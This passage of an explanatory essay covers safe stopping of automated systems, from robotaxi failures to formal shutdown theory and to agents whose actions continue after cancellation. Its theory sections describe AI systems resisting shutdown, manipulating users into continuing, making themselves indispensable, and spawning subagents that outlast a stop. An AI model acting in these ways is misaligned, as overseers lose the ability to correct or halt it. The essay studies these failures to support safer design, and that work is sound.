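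The proof holds for every possible value of these symbols, which no number of test drives could show, but it does not show that the designer chose the right values. On wet leaves the true *b* may be half what the designer assumed, and a cyclist would exceed this *V* several times over.

Despite its name, passive motion safety depends on the brakes, so it is more like a guarantee that a backup maneuver exists than like a spacecraft's drift. It also protects people only from the robot's own motion. Mitsch and colleagues warn that a passively safe robot can stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. They therefore also prove a stronger property, "passive friendly" safety, which leaves others room to stop. If the pedestrian takes a second to react and then slows at 1.5 metres per second squared, the required distance rises from 3 metres to about 5.3.

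That stronger promise depends on assumptions about other people's reactions and brakes, and it fails if they aren't paying attention. The weaker promise is not enough on a road, where a car may stop in front of a lorry travelling at 60 miles an hour.

### What driverless cars do when they cannot continue

The condition an automated vehicle should reach after a failure is called a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Under the standard, the car can stop in its lane or make a longer maneuver to get out of traffic.

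A car can stop in its lane with only its brakes and rough information about what is behind it. Pulling over also requires working steering, a clear view of the next lane and kerb, and a correct diagnosis of what has just gone wrong. If the car is stopping because its software has misjudged its surroundings, pulling over relies on the same judgement.

### When pulling over dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath.

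If the car had stayed where it first stopped, it would have been in a minimal risk condition. But according to Cruise's recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to about 7 miles an hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

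Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the collision for Cruise, found that a side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view. The software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

Proofs of safe motion can have the same gap. Bouraine and colleagues assume that the space the robot occupies is within the area it can see is free of objects. This is reasonable for a robot that has not hit anything, but after a collision, the area underneath it is where a person is most likely to be.

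Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a collision of this kind. The company estimated that without the change, a similar event could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. American drivers kill about one person per 80 million miles, so this fault might have caused severe injuries about as often as human drivers cause deaths. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the revised software could build up a long driverless record.

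Cruise's early crash reports to federal regulators left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Comparisons of robotaxi failures rely heavily on what operators disclose, and admitting that a maneuver injured someone is more damaging than admitting that a car visibly blocked a street.

### When stopping blocked the streets

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. At its peak, 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless cars that stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

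The cars still had their own power. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may request confirmation from staff that it is safe to go. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

If staff can answer 100 requests an hour from driverless cars and 150 arrive, 50 cars will be waiting after the first hour, and the last in line will wait another half hour. Staffing that copes with scattered requests can fail when one event triggers many at once. Similarly, the flood at Fukushima disabled generators that were meant to back one another up.

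Waiting for confirmation is a cautious default for one car at one junction. Waymo introduced it when its fleet was smaller and says it had worked in smaller power cuts. The company eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Its account omits how many cars stopped and how long they stood in the road, so readers cannot calculate how often the default failed.

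A larger stoppage took place in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), a pseudonymous article that cites the city's traffic police, reports that more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Nobody had publicly explained the cause when the article appeared about a week later.

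Stopping therefore did not make everyone in the car safe. A passenger can get out of a car stopped at the kerb, but a passenger stopped in the middle lane of a busy road has to either wait in the path of other vehicles or walk across it. The danger depended on where the car stopped, as it did for the burning train in the Hokuriku Tunnel.

### A stopped car still uses power

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* in The Machine Record, a registry of incidents involving automated systems. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the dead cars blocked traffic for hours. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught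 fire on July 4* that one car also caught fire after driving over a firework. The Machine Record lists no injuries.

A stationary robotaxi keeps running its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these use 2.5 kilowatts and the car has 10 kilowatt-hours left, it can stand in traffic for four hours before it no longer has enough charge to drive away. So a stopped car has a grace period too. One remote command may be enough to move it during that time, but once the battery runs out it needs a tow truck, which has to get through traffic that the stopped car has made worse.

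A conventional car can also run out of fuel in a jam, but its driver can usually switch off the engine to save fuel or push the car aside. An operator with dozens of identical cars on similar schedules is more likely to have many run low at the same place and time.

### Which default did more harm

In these cases, pulling over caused worse injuries than stopping. When the Cruise car pulled over, it seriously injured a person who would have been hurt less if it had stayed still. Accounts of the later stoppages mostly describe delays, fear and blocked streets.

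The Cruise collision doesn't show that cars should always stop where they are. It was one bad result among an unknown number of pull-overs, most of which presumably left cars safely at the kerb and went unreported. A car stopped in the road can also harm people without touching them. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had a clear lane.

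Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives. Pulling over is then worth the risk only if the chance of dragging someone is below 1 in 10,000. The chance is probably far lower than that when a driverless car loses its data connection on an ordinary street without hitting anything. It is far higher after a collision with a pedestrian, so the car should then stay still until a person has looked underneath.

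Cruise's change followed this logic, since it kept cars still after certain collisions but let them pull over in other cases. Waymo is making the opposite change for dark traffic lights, giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions "more decisively". It is also updating its emergency plans and its training for firefighters and police. The cars should block fewer junctions, but safety there will depend more on the software's judgement and less on a person's confirmation.

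Each change is a reasonable response to the event that prompted it. Both also show that operators tend to learn which default is wrong by watching it fail. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities, and the cars kept encountering situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). What happens in an unfamiliar situation depends on the car's default, and a larger fleet repeats the same default in more places at once.

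Designers and operators can avoid some of the harm from stopping without having the software drive more. Doors that passengers can always open from inside would have helped some of the people stuck in Wuhan. Operators could limit how many cars enter an area where a single event might stop them all, and send cars to charge before a large crowd gathers. It would also help if a car with a low battery pulled out of traffic, but only if it did so early, because it may have nowhere to go once the streets are full.

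## What formal theory says about AI systems that are safe to switch off

When a driverless car stops in the middle of a busy road, its stopping mechanism has worked, but the people in and around it may still be in danger. Switching off other AI systems can also leave people in danger, so people need to know both whether a system will let them switch it off and what condition the world will be in afterwards.

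Most theoretical work has been about whether an AI system will let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once and bypass its human overseer, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer working life, so that they won't give up anything to delay shutdown. Such an agent could behave exactly as Thornley intends and still leave a dam's gate stuck if someone switched it off halfway through repairing the gate.

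### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put both questions into one model, which they call a shutdown problem. First, the AI makes decisions that can affect the human and the surroundings. The human observes part of the situation and either requests shutdown (*H* = 0) or doesn't. The AI then decides how to respond, and the system either shuts down (*S* = 0) or carries on. The outcome has a value *U* to the human. A policy, the AI's whole plan of action, is beneficial if the expected value of *U* is at least zero.

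The model also needs the value the human would get if the system shut down after making the same early decisions. Call this *U*<sub>off</sub>. Carey and Everitt set three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system is certain to shut down.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, the expected value of *U* is lower than that of *U*<sub>off</sub>.
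- Caution: the expected value of *U*<sub>off</sub> is at least zero.

The proof that these make a policy beneficial is short. Take each thing the human might observe in turn. If carrying on would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. In every other case, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. Averaging over all the cases gives

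E[U] ≥ E[U<sub>off</sub>] ≥ 0

Obedience and vigilance give the first inequality, and caution is the second.

Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose a conversation is worth +1 to half of its users and −1 to the rest, and stopping is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone and stops when asked, the users who dislike it leave and get 0, so the average across all users is +½. The chatbot could break these conditions by talking users out of leaving, or by opening a new window after they ask it to stop.

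Vigilance is a demanding condition because it must hold with certainty, which may require constant supervision. It does allow unnecessary shutdown requests, so even a human who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant.

### A boiler that nobody can afford to switch off

Suppose an AI system replaces the relief valve on a boiler in a block of flats. The old valve had a spring and opened by itself when the pressure got too high. The new one is motor-driven, and only the AI can operate it. The AI then runs the boiler badly, wasting fuel and leaving the tenants cold. Letting the AI continue is worth −20. If the AI stops, the valve stays shut and the boiler may burst, which is worth −50.

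A vigilant human compares the two figures and leaves the system running. The AI would stop if asked, but nobody asks, so it never disobeys. Obedience and vigilance both hold, yet the tenants are still 20 worse off than neutral. Carey and Everitt describe this loophole as an AI making itself indispensable. Requiring caution closes the loophole, because a policy that makes stopping worth −50 fails that condition.

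If the AI had left the spring valve in place, stopping would have been worth 0, and the human could have switched the AI off and lost nothing. Caution therefore limits what an AI may do long before anyone thinks of stopping it, which makes caution the closest of the three conditions to passive safety.

Obedience and vigilance without caution guarantee only that people do at least as well as they would by shutting the system down. Carey and Everitt prove that this guarantee survives a change in what people want, provided they stay vigilant. The boiler meets this standard because −20 is better than −50, but the tenants, who keep full control, can choose only between two bad outcomes.

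Theorists have found it easier to assume that an AI is cautious than to make it cautious. Carey and Everitt analyse utility indifference, an older method that gives an AI a compensating reward so that it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. Their proof that the method works assumes that every policy available to the AI is already cautious. They also propose an algorithm that maximises a task reward subject to all three conditions. But checking caution exactly requires the human's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could build an AI to maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations.

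Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds on this work with an agent that has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Nayebi proves that such an agent will wait for human approval, and that an agent that accepts correction can still do harm on average. To show that this agent benefits people, Nayebi assumes vigilance and adds caution "by design".

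Nayebi's version of caution is also weaker. In the single-round model, it is the average value of shutting down in the AI's starting state, before the AI has done anything. The boiler would pass, because the spring valve was still there at the start. Another of Nayebi's proofs treats shutdown as a move to an empty state with zero reward from then on. This is convenient for studying whether an AI will resist shutdown, but it cannot represent a boiler that bursts an hour after the AI has stopped.

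### An average can hide a disaster

Caution is a condition on an expected value, so good outcomes can make up for bad ones. Suppose stopping a system is worth +1 in 99 per cent of circumstances and −50 in the other 1 per cent. Then

E[U<sub>off</sub>] = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = 0.49

and the policy passes. A passively safe design would fail, because it has to be safe in every circumstance that the claim covers.

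Carey and Everitt assume that the utility figures already include any aversion to risk. In this example, the policy fails if the human rates the disaster as worse than −99. This is consistent, but it makes any claim of caution depend on the utility someone assigns to the disaster and on how often they think the bad circumstances occur, both of which are usually guesses for rare accidents.

A bigger difficulty is that power cuts do not strike at random. To calculate *U*<sub>off</sub>, Carey and Everitt imagine switching the system off in all circumstances alike, whatever might have caused it to stop. But suppose the dangerous 1 per cent are freezing, stormy nights, and half of all power cuts happen on such nights. The average value of a stop caused by a power cut is then

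0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5

The policy meets the definition of cautious, but an actual power cut does great harm on average. Similarly, the earthquake that cut the Fukushima plant off from the grid also caused the tsunami that disabled its backup generators.

A vigilant human can avoid the bad cases by not requesting shutdown on a stormy night. This works for shutdowns that people choose, which are the ones the theorem covers, but not for power cuts, whose timing people don't control.

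A practical repair would be to name the losses and hazards that the claim covers, require the stop to be safe in all of those cases, and use averages only for minor harms such as lost work. Requiring *U*<sub>off</sub> to be at least zero in every possible circumstance would be too strict. No machine could pass, because someone can always imagine a circumstance, such as a meteorite strike, in which stopping would be unsafe.

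Caution also has to hold at each moment separately, because a system that is safe to stop at noon may be dangerous to stop at one o'clock. Carey and Everitt's model contains a single shutdown decision, and they treat a longer task as a series of these decisions.

### Zero compared with what

Carey and Everitt call zero a "neutral" level of utility and point out that anyone can shift a utility function to put zero where they need it. Requiring caution therefore rules nothing out until someone decides what counts as neutral.

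Researchers who design AI systems to have little impact face the same choice, because they need a default world to measure that impact against. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes three such defaults. To see how they differ, suppose an AI took over heating the flats from a caretaker in October. By January the caretaker has found another job, and if the AI stops, the pipes will freeze.

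| Baseline | A stop in January is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The flats as they were in October | Harmful, though the AI also gets the blame for winter |
| Initial inaction | The flats in January if the AI had never acted | Harmful, because the caretaker would have kept them warm |
| Future inaction | The flats if the AI does nothing from now on | Harmless, whatever happens |

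Impact researchers often use a step-by-step version of the future-inaction baseline because the alternatives can encourage bad behavior. An AI judged against the initial state would try to prevent all change, including change that other people want. One judged against initial inaction might later undo its own good work to return the world to how it would have been without it. The step-by-step version avoids both problems and, according to *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty". That property makes it useless as a test of caution, because stopping the AI is the same as doing nothing from now on, so every policy would pass.

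Carey and Everitt suggest impact measures as a way to approximate caution without knowing exactly what people value. One such measure, attainable utility preservation, compares how well the AI could achieve various goals after an action with how well it could achieve them after doing nothing. This may discourage some irreversible actions, but it describes what the AI could achieve if it kept running. An AI that has removed a spring valve can still control the pressure itself, so the measure might barely register the removal, even though it made stopping the AI dangerous.

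Other researchers also treat the baseline as unsettled. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a simulated environment for studying side effects, identifies a disadvantage of every option and warns that the step-by-step baseline may favour inaction when safety requires action. Work on defining harm faces the same difficulty. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter if tipping is the default, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. The paper gives no general method for choosing the default. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) lets whoever is asking about harm choose the default action, and discusses cases where the default is harmful.

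*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures harm on a scale between two reference points. The first is the value people would get if nobody deployed the AI, and the second is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. If the first is 0 and the second is −1,000, an outcome of −50 is 5 per cent of the way to losing everything that makes the world suit people, while a broken vase hardly counts. The paper applies the scale to a running AI, but the scale could also measure how bad things are after a shutdown, which a test of whether the value is at least zero cannot do.

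Comparing the result of a stop with a world without the AI can be too easy a test of passive safety, though it is a sensible way to decide whether to deploy the AI. If the boiler was already about to burst before the AI was deployed, a stop that leaves it slightly less likely to burst passes the test, even though the tenants are still in danger. Or suppose an AI has raised the value of a hospital's work from 0 to 100, and a sudden stop would drop it to 5. The stop passes, although patients who depended on the better service could die. A fixed list of conditions that must hold after a stop, such as a pressure limit for the boiler, would be harder to satisfy by accident.

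### What counts as switched off

In Carey and Everitt's model, an AI system counts as shut down only when its subagents, the other AI systems it has set to work, have shut down too. The model separates the AI's decision to comply from the shutdown itself, so it can represent an AI that tries to comply but fails the obedience condition because it has created subagents it can't stop.

However, caution then covers only the case in which every subagent has stopped, and a real failure may stop only some of them. Suppose one subagent controls a boiler's burner and another its water supply. It may be safe to stop both, but if only the water subagent stops, the boiler will run dry with the burner still lit. With ten subagents that can each stop or keep running, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations, and caution covers only one of them.

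Impact measures don't solve this problem either. Naiff and Goel explain that an AI can create subagents to get around measures meant to stop it from gaining power, because those measures cover only the AI's own actions.

Carey and Everitt recognise that switching off an advanced system directly could be dangerous, for example if it runs an electricity network, or useless if it has passed its work to others. They say shutdown should ideally end the AI's influence on the world and return control to the user responsibly. But the AI has to do some of the handover work after it receives the shutdown request, so the handover is a backup maneuver that a sudden loss of power would prevent.

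Recent proposals in law and policy have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems "to a halt in a safe state". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects that the Act does not define a safe state. Perez examined forty laws and other governance documents and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

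*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further. It says operators should be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as stop them, and it makes whoever controls the agent's computing environment responsible for doing so. This is useful if the operators are present and the effects are reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead recommends planning which functions must continue through independent alternatives. This comes closer to passive safety if those alternatives are already running, as a spring valve beside the AI's motor valve would be.

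### Plans that can be aborted

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, imagines telling an AI to paint a car pink. The AI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves and do the painting. Switching off the AI might not affect the machines it has already made, so he distinguishes between a shutdown button and an abort button. An AI with an abort button would design the machines so that an "abort" instruction could make them and all their copies destroy themselves at any time. A plan is abortable if carrying out part of it and then aborting would have very little impact on the world.

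Like caution, this requires the AI to prepare for interruption from the start. But the abort is a backup maneuver that works only if somebody gives the instruction, the AI takes some small further action, and the machines respond, so the machines will keep painting if the AI loses power first.

An abort that misses a few machines also achieves very little. If one machine and all its descendants copy themselves every hour, there will be about 17 million machines after a day. An abort that works on all but one in a million leaves 17, and within 20 hours there will be about 17 million again.

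The machines would be passively safe against a lost connection if they expired without needing a command. Each could carry a timer that destroys it unless it receives a new signal every ten minutes, much as trackside railway equipment turns its signals red when messages stop arriving. But a timer can break, and a machine with a broken timer might pass the fault on to its copies. Building the machines from an ingredient that doesn't exist in their surroundings would be safer still, because they would run out of material whatever their instructions. Kletz gave chemical engineers similar advice, since a plant can't leak a substance it doesn't contain.

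Expiry is safe only if the unfinished job is harmless. Leaving a car half-painted does no harm, but machines replacing its brake lines would have to finish the job or leave the old lines working until the new ones were ready.

### AI systems that try to switch themselves off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) and *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) address the common fear that a capable AI would resist shutdown. Both propose giving the AI the goal of being shut down and putting a barrier between it and that goal. The AI would do useful work while it couldn't get past the barrier, but if it became dangerously capable, it would break through and switch itself off.

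This design stops the AI when it acquires the dangerous ability, whatever it is doing at the time. Because nobody chooses that moment, the AI needs to be safe to stop at any time, even more so than a system with an ordinary off switch.

Goldstein and Robinson consider shutdown a safe goal, partly because "when an AGI is shut down, it will stop acting". They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can plan strategically across a wide range of tasks. However, equipment that the AI controls, such as a boiler, can keep running after the AI stops. They do discuss a few ways that pursuing shutdown could cause harm. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences to prevent people from disabling it permanently. An AI with access to a bomb might destroy many people along with itself. One that regarded all its copies as part of itself might even try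 to destroy the world to make sure that none survived.

In "Shutdown-Seeking AI", Goldstein and Robinson are less worried about subagents. They expect a shutdown-seeking AI to face the same risks that human designers do, and therefore to give its subagents the same safe goal. This argument is weak for what happens after shutdown, because the AI has then fully achieved its goal and loses nothing if a subagent keeps running.

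Conitzer wants the AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly", without influencing the world much. The AI might otherwise blow up the world, create other powerful systems to make sure it really has shut down, or delay while it changes the world to suit its plan. Conitzer thinks research on low-impact and reversible actions could help. But a graceful shutdown may not be quick. An AI that runs a power grid might need hours to hand over control safely, during which a dangerously capable system would still be running.

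Conitzer's most relevant worry is that the barrier might hold for years, and people might come to rely on the AI, perhaps for their survival, before it finds a way through and shuts down. People could return to an older, less capable AI if the damage wasn't too immediate. But if the AI got through because of something new in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the older systems might use it to shut down too. Conitzer therefore recommends barriers that an AI either gets through at once or never gets through. These would make a late, surprising shutdown less likely, but they would not protect against other causes of a late stop, such as a power cut or the operator's bankruptcy.

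Dependence on an AI can make its policy less cautious even if the AI never changes its behaviour. Suppose stopping the AI is worth +12 at first, because some of its improvements would remain. If this value falls by 1 each month as staff who could do the job by hand leave, stopping becomes harmful after a year. The policy is then cautious only for a limited time, and somebody has to keep measuring the value of stopping.

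### Tasks with no safe place to stop

Some useful tasks cannot be safely interrupted at every step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot but likely to cause a crash for a car on a highway. Starting the comparison with doing nothing at an earlier point doesn't help if the AI took over from a human driver when the car was already moving. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car about to enter a bend, and extend the point to any task that takes a sequence of actions and is harmful to interrupt.

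Some useful AI systems, such as chatbots and translation systems, can usually stop in the middle of a sentence without hurting anyone. The problem arises when a task has to pass through a state that is worse than both its beginning and its end. A robot surgeon's result is worth 0 if it stops before the first cut and +10 if it finishes, but might be worth −50 if it stops while the patient is open. Stopping at that point is safe only if someone else is ready to take over, which is a backup maneuver.

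Designers can sometimes change the task instead. For example, an AI that updates a hospital's records could edit a copy, then switch to it in one step once it is complete. Staff would have the old records if the AI stopped before the switch and the new ones if it stopped afterwards. If it edited the original records directly, stopping halfway would leave them inconsistent. Using a copy takes more storage and time, much as the safer approach to a space station takes more propellant.

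Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how likely an interruption is. Suppose a direct plan is worth 10 if it finishes and −50 if something interrupts it, while a cautious plan is worth 6 if it finishes and 0 if interrupted. With a chance *p* of interruption, the cautious plan is better when

6(1 − p) > 10(1 − p) − 50p

which means when *p* is above about 7 per cent. If an interruption would cost 5,000 instead of 50, the threshold drops to about 1 in 1,250. Caution is therefore cheap insurance for systems that could do great harm, but it may not pay for an AI that sorts holiday photos.

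When a task can't be made safe to stop, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* suggests having experts design a safe policy to compare the AI with. Designing one takes time and is not always possible, and the paper calls the general problem unsolved. Any such policy for a moving car would have to keep steering and braking, so the car would still need power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether an AI should always shut down on request. He argues that different behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances, and that some methods for preventing resistance to shutdown reduce performance too much. In one of his examples, an agent trained in Thornley's way often passes up rewards it could have collected by staying on longer.

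An exception for the robot surgeon would be reasonable if its designers defined it in advance and kept it short. A general rule that an AI may refuse to stop whenever stopping would do harm is much riskier, because an AI could qualify by making itself indispensable. Under that rule, the AI that removed the boiler's spring valve would be allowed to keep running. Even a well-chosen exception only lets an AI refuse requests to stop, so the surgeon would still need a backup in case the power failed.

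## What experiments and outages show about stopping AI agents in use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as databases, email and payment systems. An operator can end the program in a fraction of a second, but anything it has already started on other computers can continue for hours or months.

### What an agent leaves behind

Suppose a company tells an agent to move its customer database, a million records, to a new server. The agent rents the server, gets an administrator's password and starts a second agent to copy the records. The first agent also orders extra storage, emails the company's branches to use the new server from the morning, and schedules a job to delete the old database at 2 a.m., when the copying should have finished. At 11 p.m., with 600,000 records copied, an operator stops the first agent.

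| What is left | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|
| A half-finished copy | The new server holds an incomplete database |
| The deletion job | The old database disappears at 2 a.m. |
| The rented server | The company keeps paying for it |
| The storage order | The supplier delivers and sends a bill |
| The administrator's password | Any program that has it can still change the data |
| The emails | Staff start using the new server in the morning |
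| The second agent | It keeps copying |

The deletion job is the most urgent problem. If the second agent copies 100,000 records an hour, 900,000 will have reached the new server by 2 a.m., and the company will lose the other 100,000. If the operator stops the second agent too, the company will lose 400,000 records. Either way, the stop is safe for only three hours unless somebody cancels the deletion. The plan would probably fail Carey and Everitt's caution condition.

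Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the agent's access token and sees the program exit. But a queue on another company's system has already accepted a message from the agent, so a remote program can still turn a reservation into a purchase. This can happen under two widely used standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. Zhu and Wang point out that under both, cancelling a task is a request that the other side tries to honour, and a reply does not prove that the work has stopped.

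### Permissions that run out

Software engineers have developed several designs for handling a program that suddenly stops responding. The lease is the closest to passive safety. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) define it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. The holder must renew the lease to keep those rights. If the holder crashes or loses its connection, the rights expire without anyone having to contact it.

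Gray and Cheriton designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change.

The holder has to stop relying on the lease slightly before the server considers it expired. Its usable term is

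t<sub>holder</sub> = t<sub>server</sub> − (delivery time) − ε

where ε is an allowance for disagreement between the two clocks. Suppose the server grants a lease of 10 seconds, the message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, and ε is 0.4 seconds. The holder then has 9.5 seconds of use and stops 9.6 seconds after the grant. An exaggerated clock error of 10 per cent has these effects:

| Clock error | Holder stops after | Server allows changes after | Result |
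|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 s | 10.0 s | Safe |
| Holder's clock slow | 10.7 s | 10.0 s | Unsafe for 0.7 s |
| Holder's clock fast | 8.7 s | 10.0 s | Safe, but the holder renews more often |
| Server's clock fast | 9.6 s | 9.1 s | Unsafe for 0.5 s |
| Server's clock slow | 9.6 s | 11.1 s | Safe, but others wait longer |

Leases therefore need clocks whose error stays within a known limit. The resource itself must also refuse late requests, because an agent could check its lease, freeze for 15 seconds and then act after the lease has expired. In tests by Zhu and Wang, cancelling a task, or retiring its authority at the source, did not stop an action that was already scheduled. The action failed only when the service receiving it also refused the old authority.

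Gray and Cheriton calculated that a 10-second lease put only about 4.5 per cent more load on their server than one that never expired. But a computer that lost a lease in their system only had to ask for the file again. An agent that loses its permission while moving a database may leave much more damage to repair, and the lease does nothing to repair it.

### Making every stop a crash

In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) propose that programs should stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. The off switch is outside the program and doesn't run any of its code. It might be an operating system command that kills the program, or the machine's power switch. A stop therefore works even if the program is faulty, and the program has to be ready to be stopped at any moment.

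Ordinary programs also have a clean shutdown procedure, which they can't use in a power cut. Candea and Fox argue that this procedure is often unnecessary and can be slower than crashing and recovering. In their informal comparison, a computer running Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart after a clean shutdown and 48 seconds after a crash, with no loss of important data. Crash-only software, which always stops by crashing, runs its recovery code at every start, so engineers are also more likely to find faults in that code before an emergency.

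The design requires programs to keep all important information in separate stores, such as databases, that can themselves survive a crash. Every message between components needs a time limit, and every resource must be leased for a limited time. Each request must also be marked as idempotent or not, where idempotent means that repeating it has no further effect. For example, "set the balance to $50" is idempotent, but "add $50" is not. These precautions slow normal operation somewhat.

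Candea and Fox limited their proposal for crash-only design to internet services that handle many short tasks inside one data centre. An agent may work for hours across systems that belong to different companies, so it can't make all of them keep suitable records. If it has already taken a step that it can't safely repeat, recovery may mean undoing that step, which is an active fallback. Crash-only design also makes a program safe to restart, but not necessarily safe to leave stopped.

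### Orders that vanish when the trader does

Stock and futures exchanges face a similar problem when a trading program loses its connection but leaves orders open, because prices may move while the trader can't change those orders. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes how a large American futures exchange handles this. If the exchange receives nothing from a trader's computer for a period the trader has chosen, it sends a test message. If nothing arrives in the next period, it closes the connection and cancels the trader's orders. With a 30-second period, orders could stay open for about a minute after the connection is lost.

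The exchange must notice the silence, find the orders and cancel them, so the arrangement looks passive only from the side of the trader, who doesn't have to do anything. During certain periods before the market opens, the exchange doesn't allow cancellation, so the procedure runs and fails. TSX's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes a similar limit at the Toronto exchange, where the state of a stock can prevent cancellation. CME offers its service only on a best-efforts basis, and CME Group's *CME Cancel on Disconnect Request* disclaims liability for losses from using it.

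Cancelling an order isn't always the safe choice either. A trader may have an open order to sell if the price falls, and cancelling it would remove that protection against a large loss. CME leaves orders in place if the trader has marked them as good until cancelled or until a given date. This lets traders decide in advance which orders should stay open if they are disconnected, but a disconnected trader may then still have orders open.

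### What current agent platforms provide

*Airlock* (2026), a proposal for containing faults among groups of agents, compares the controls documented for three popular platforms. *Airlock* lists these options for stopping:

| Platform | How to stop a run | What may continue | What the platform can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Cancel it, or stop the whole system | Some tools, and the current message | Saved state |
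| CrewAI 1.15.28 | No stop command, only limits on time and steps | Work up to the limit | Checkpoints, but a replay repeats every later task |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | Cancel it at once or after the current turn | Some tools | The state of the run or the conversation |

All three save information that helps an agent continue, which is one part of crash-only design. The comparison lists nothing that makes an agent's outside permissions expire or cancels its orders elsewhere when it disappears. CrewAI's time limit is the closest thing to a lease, but it limits the agent's run, not the life of a password the agent has obtained.

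Researchers have started to add such features. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the chipmaker NVIDIA in which each version of a run has permission to publish output until a user changes the instructions. The new version then takes over the permission, and anything left of the old one can no longer publish. This blocks outdated work only when a new version replaces the old one. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific research whose agents use leases to show whether each session is working, waiting or idle. A lapsed lease signals to other programs that an agent may be gone, but doesn't by itself withdraw the agent's access to anything.

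### Interrupting agents on purpose

Few controlled studies have interrupted agents and examined what was left. Five differently worded searches of arXiv preprints from mid-2025 onward found only a handful, though they may have missed work published elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, also found that researchers rarely test whether agents stop acting on cancelled obligations.

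In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, with small scripted programs instead of AI models. On every framework, an action could still take effect after the caller had been told the run was cancelled. Whether cancellation worked depended on details an operator would not see. In three frameworks, it worked if a tool was written so that Python could interrupt it, but failed if the same tool ran in a separate thread. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the overrunning work had finished.

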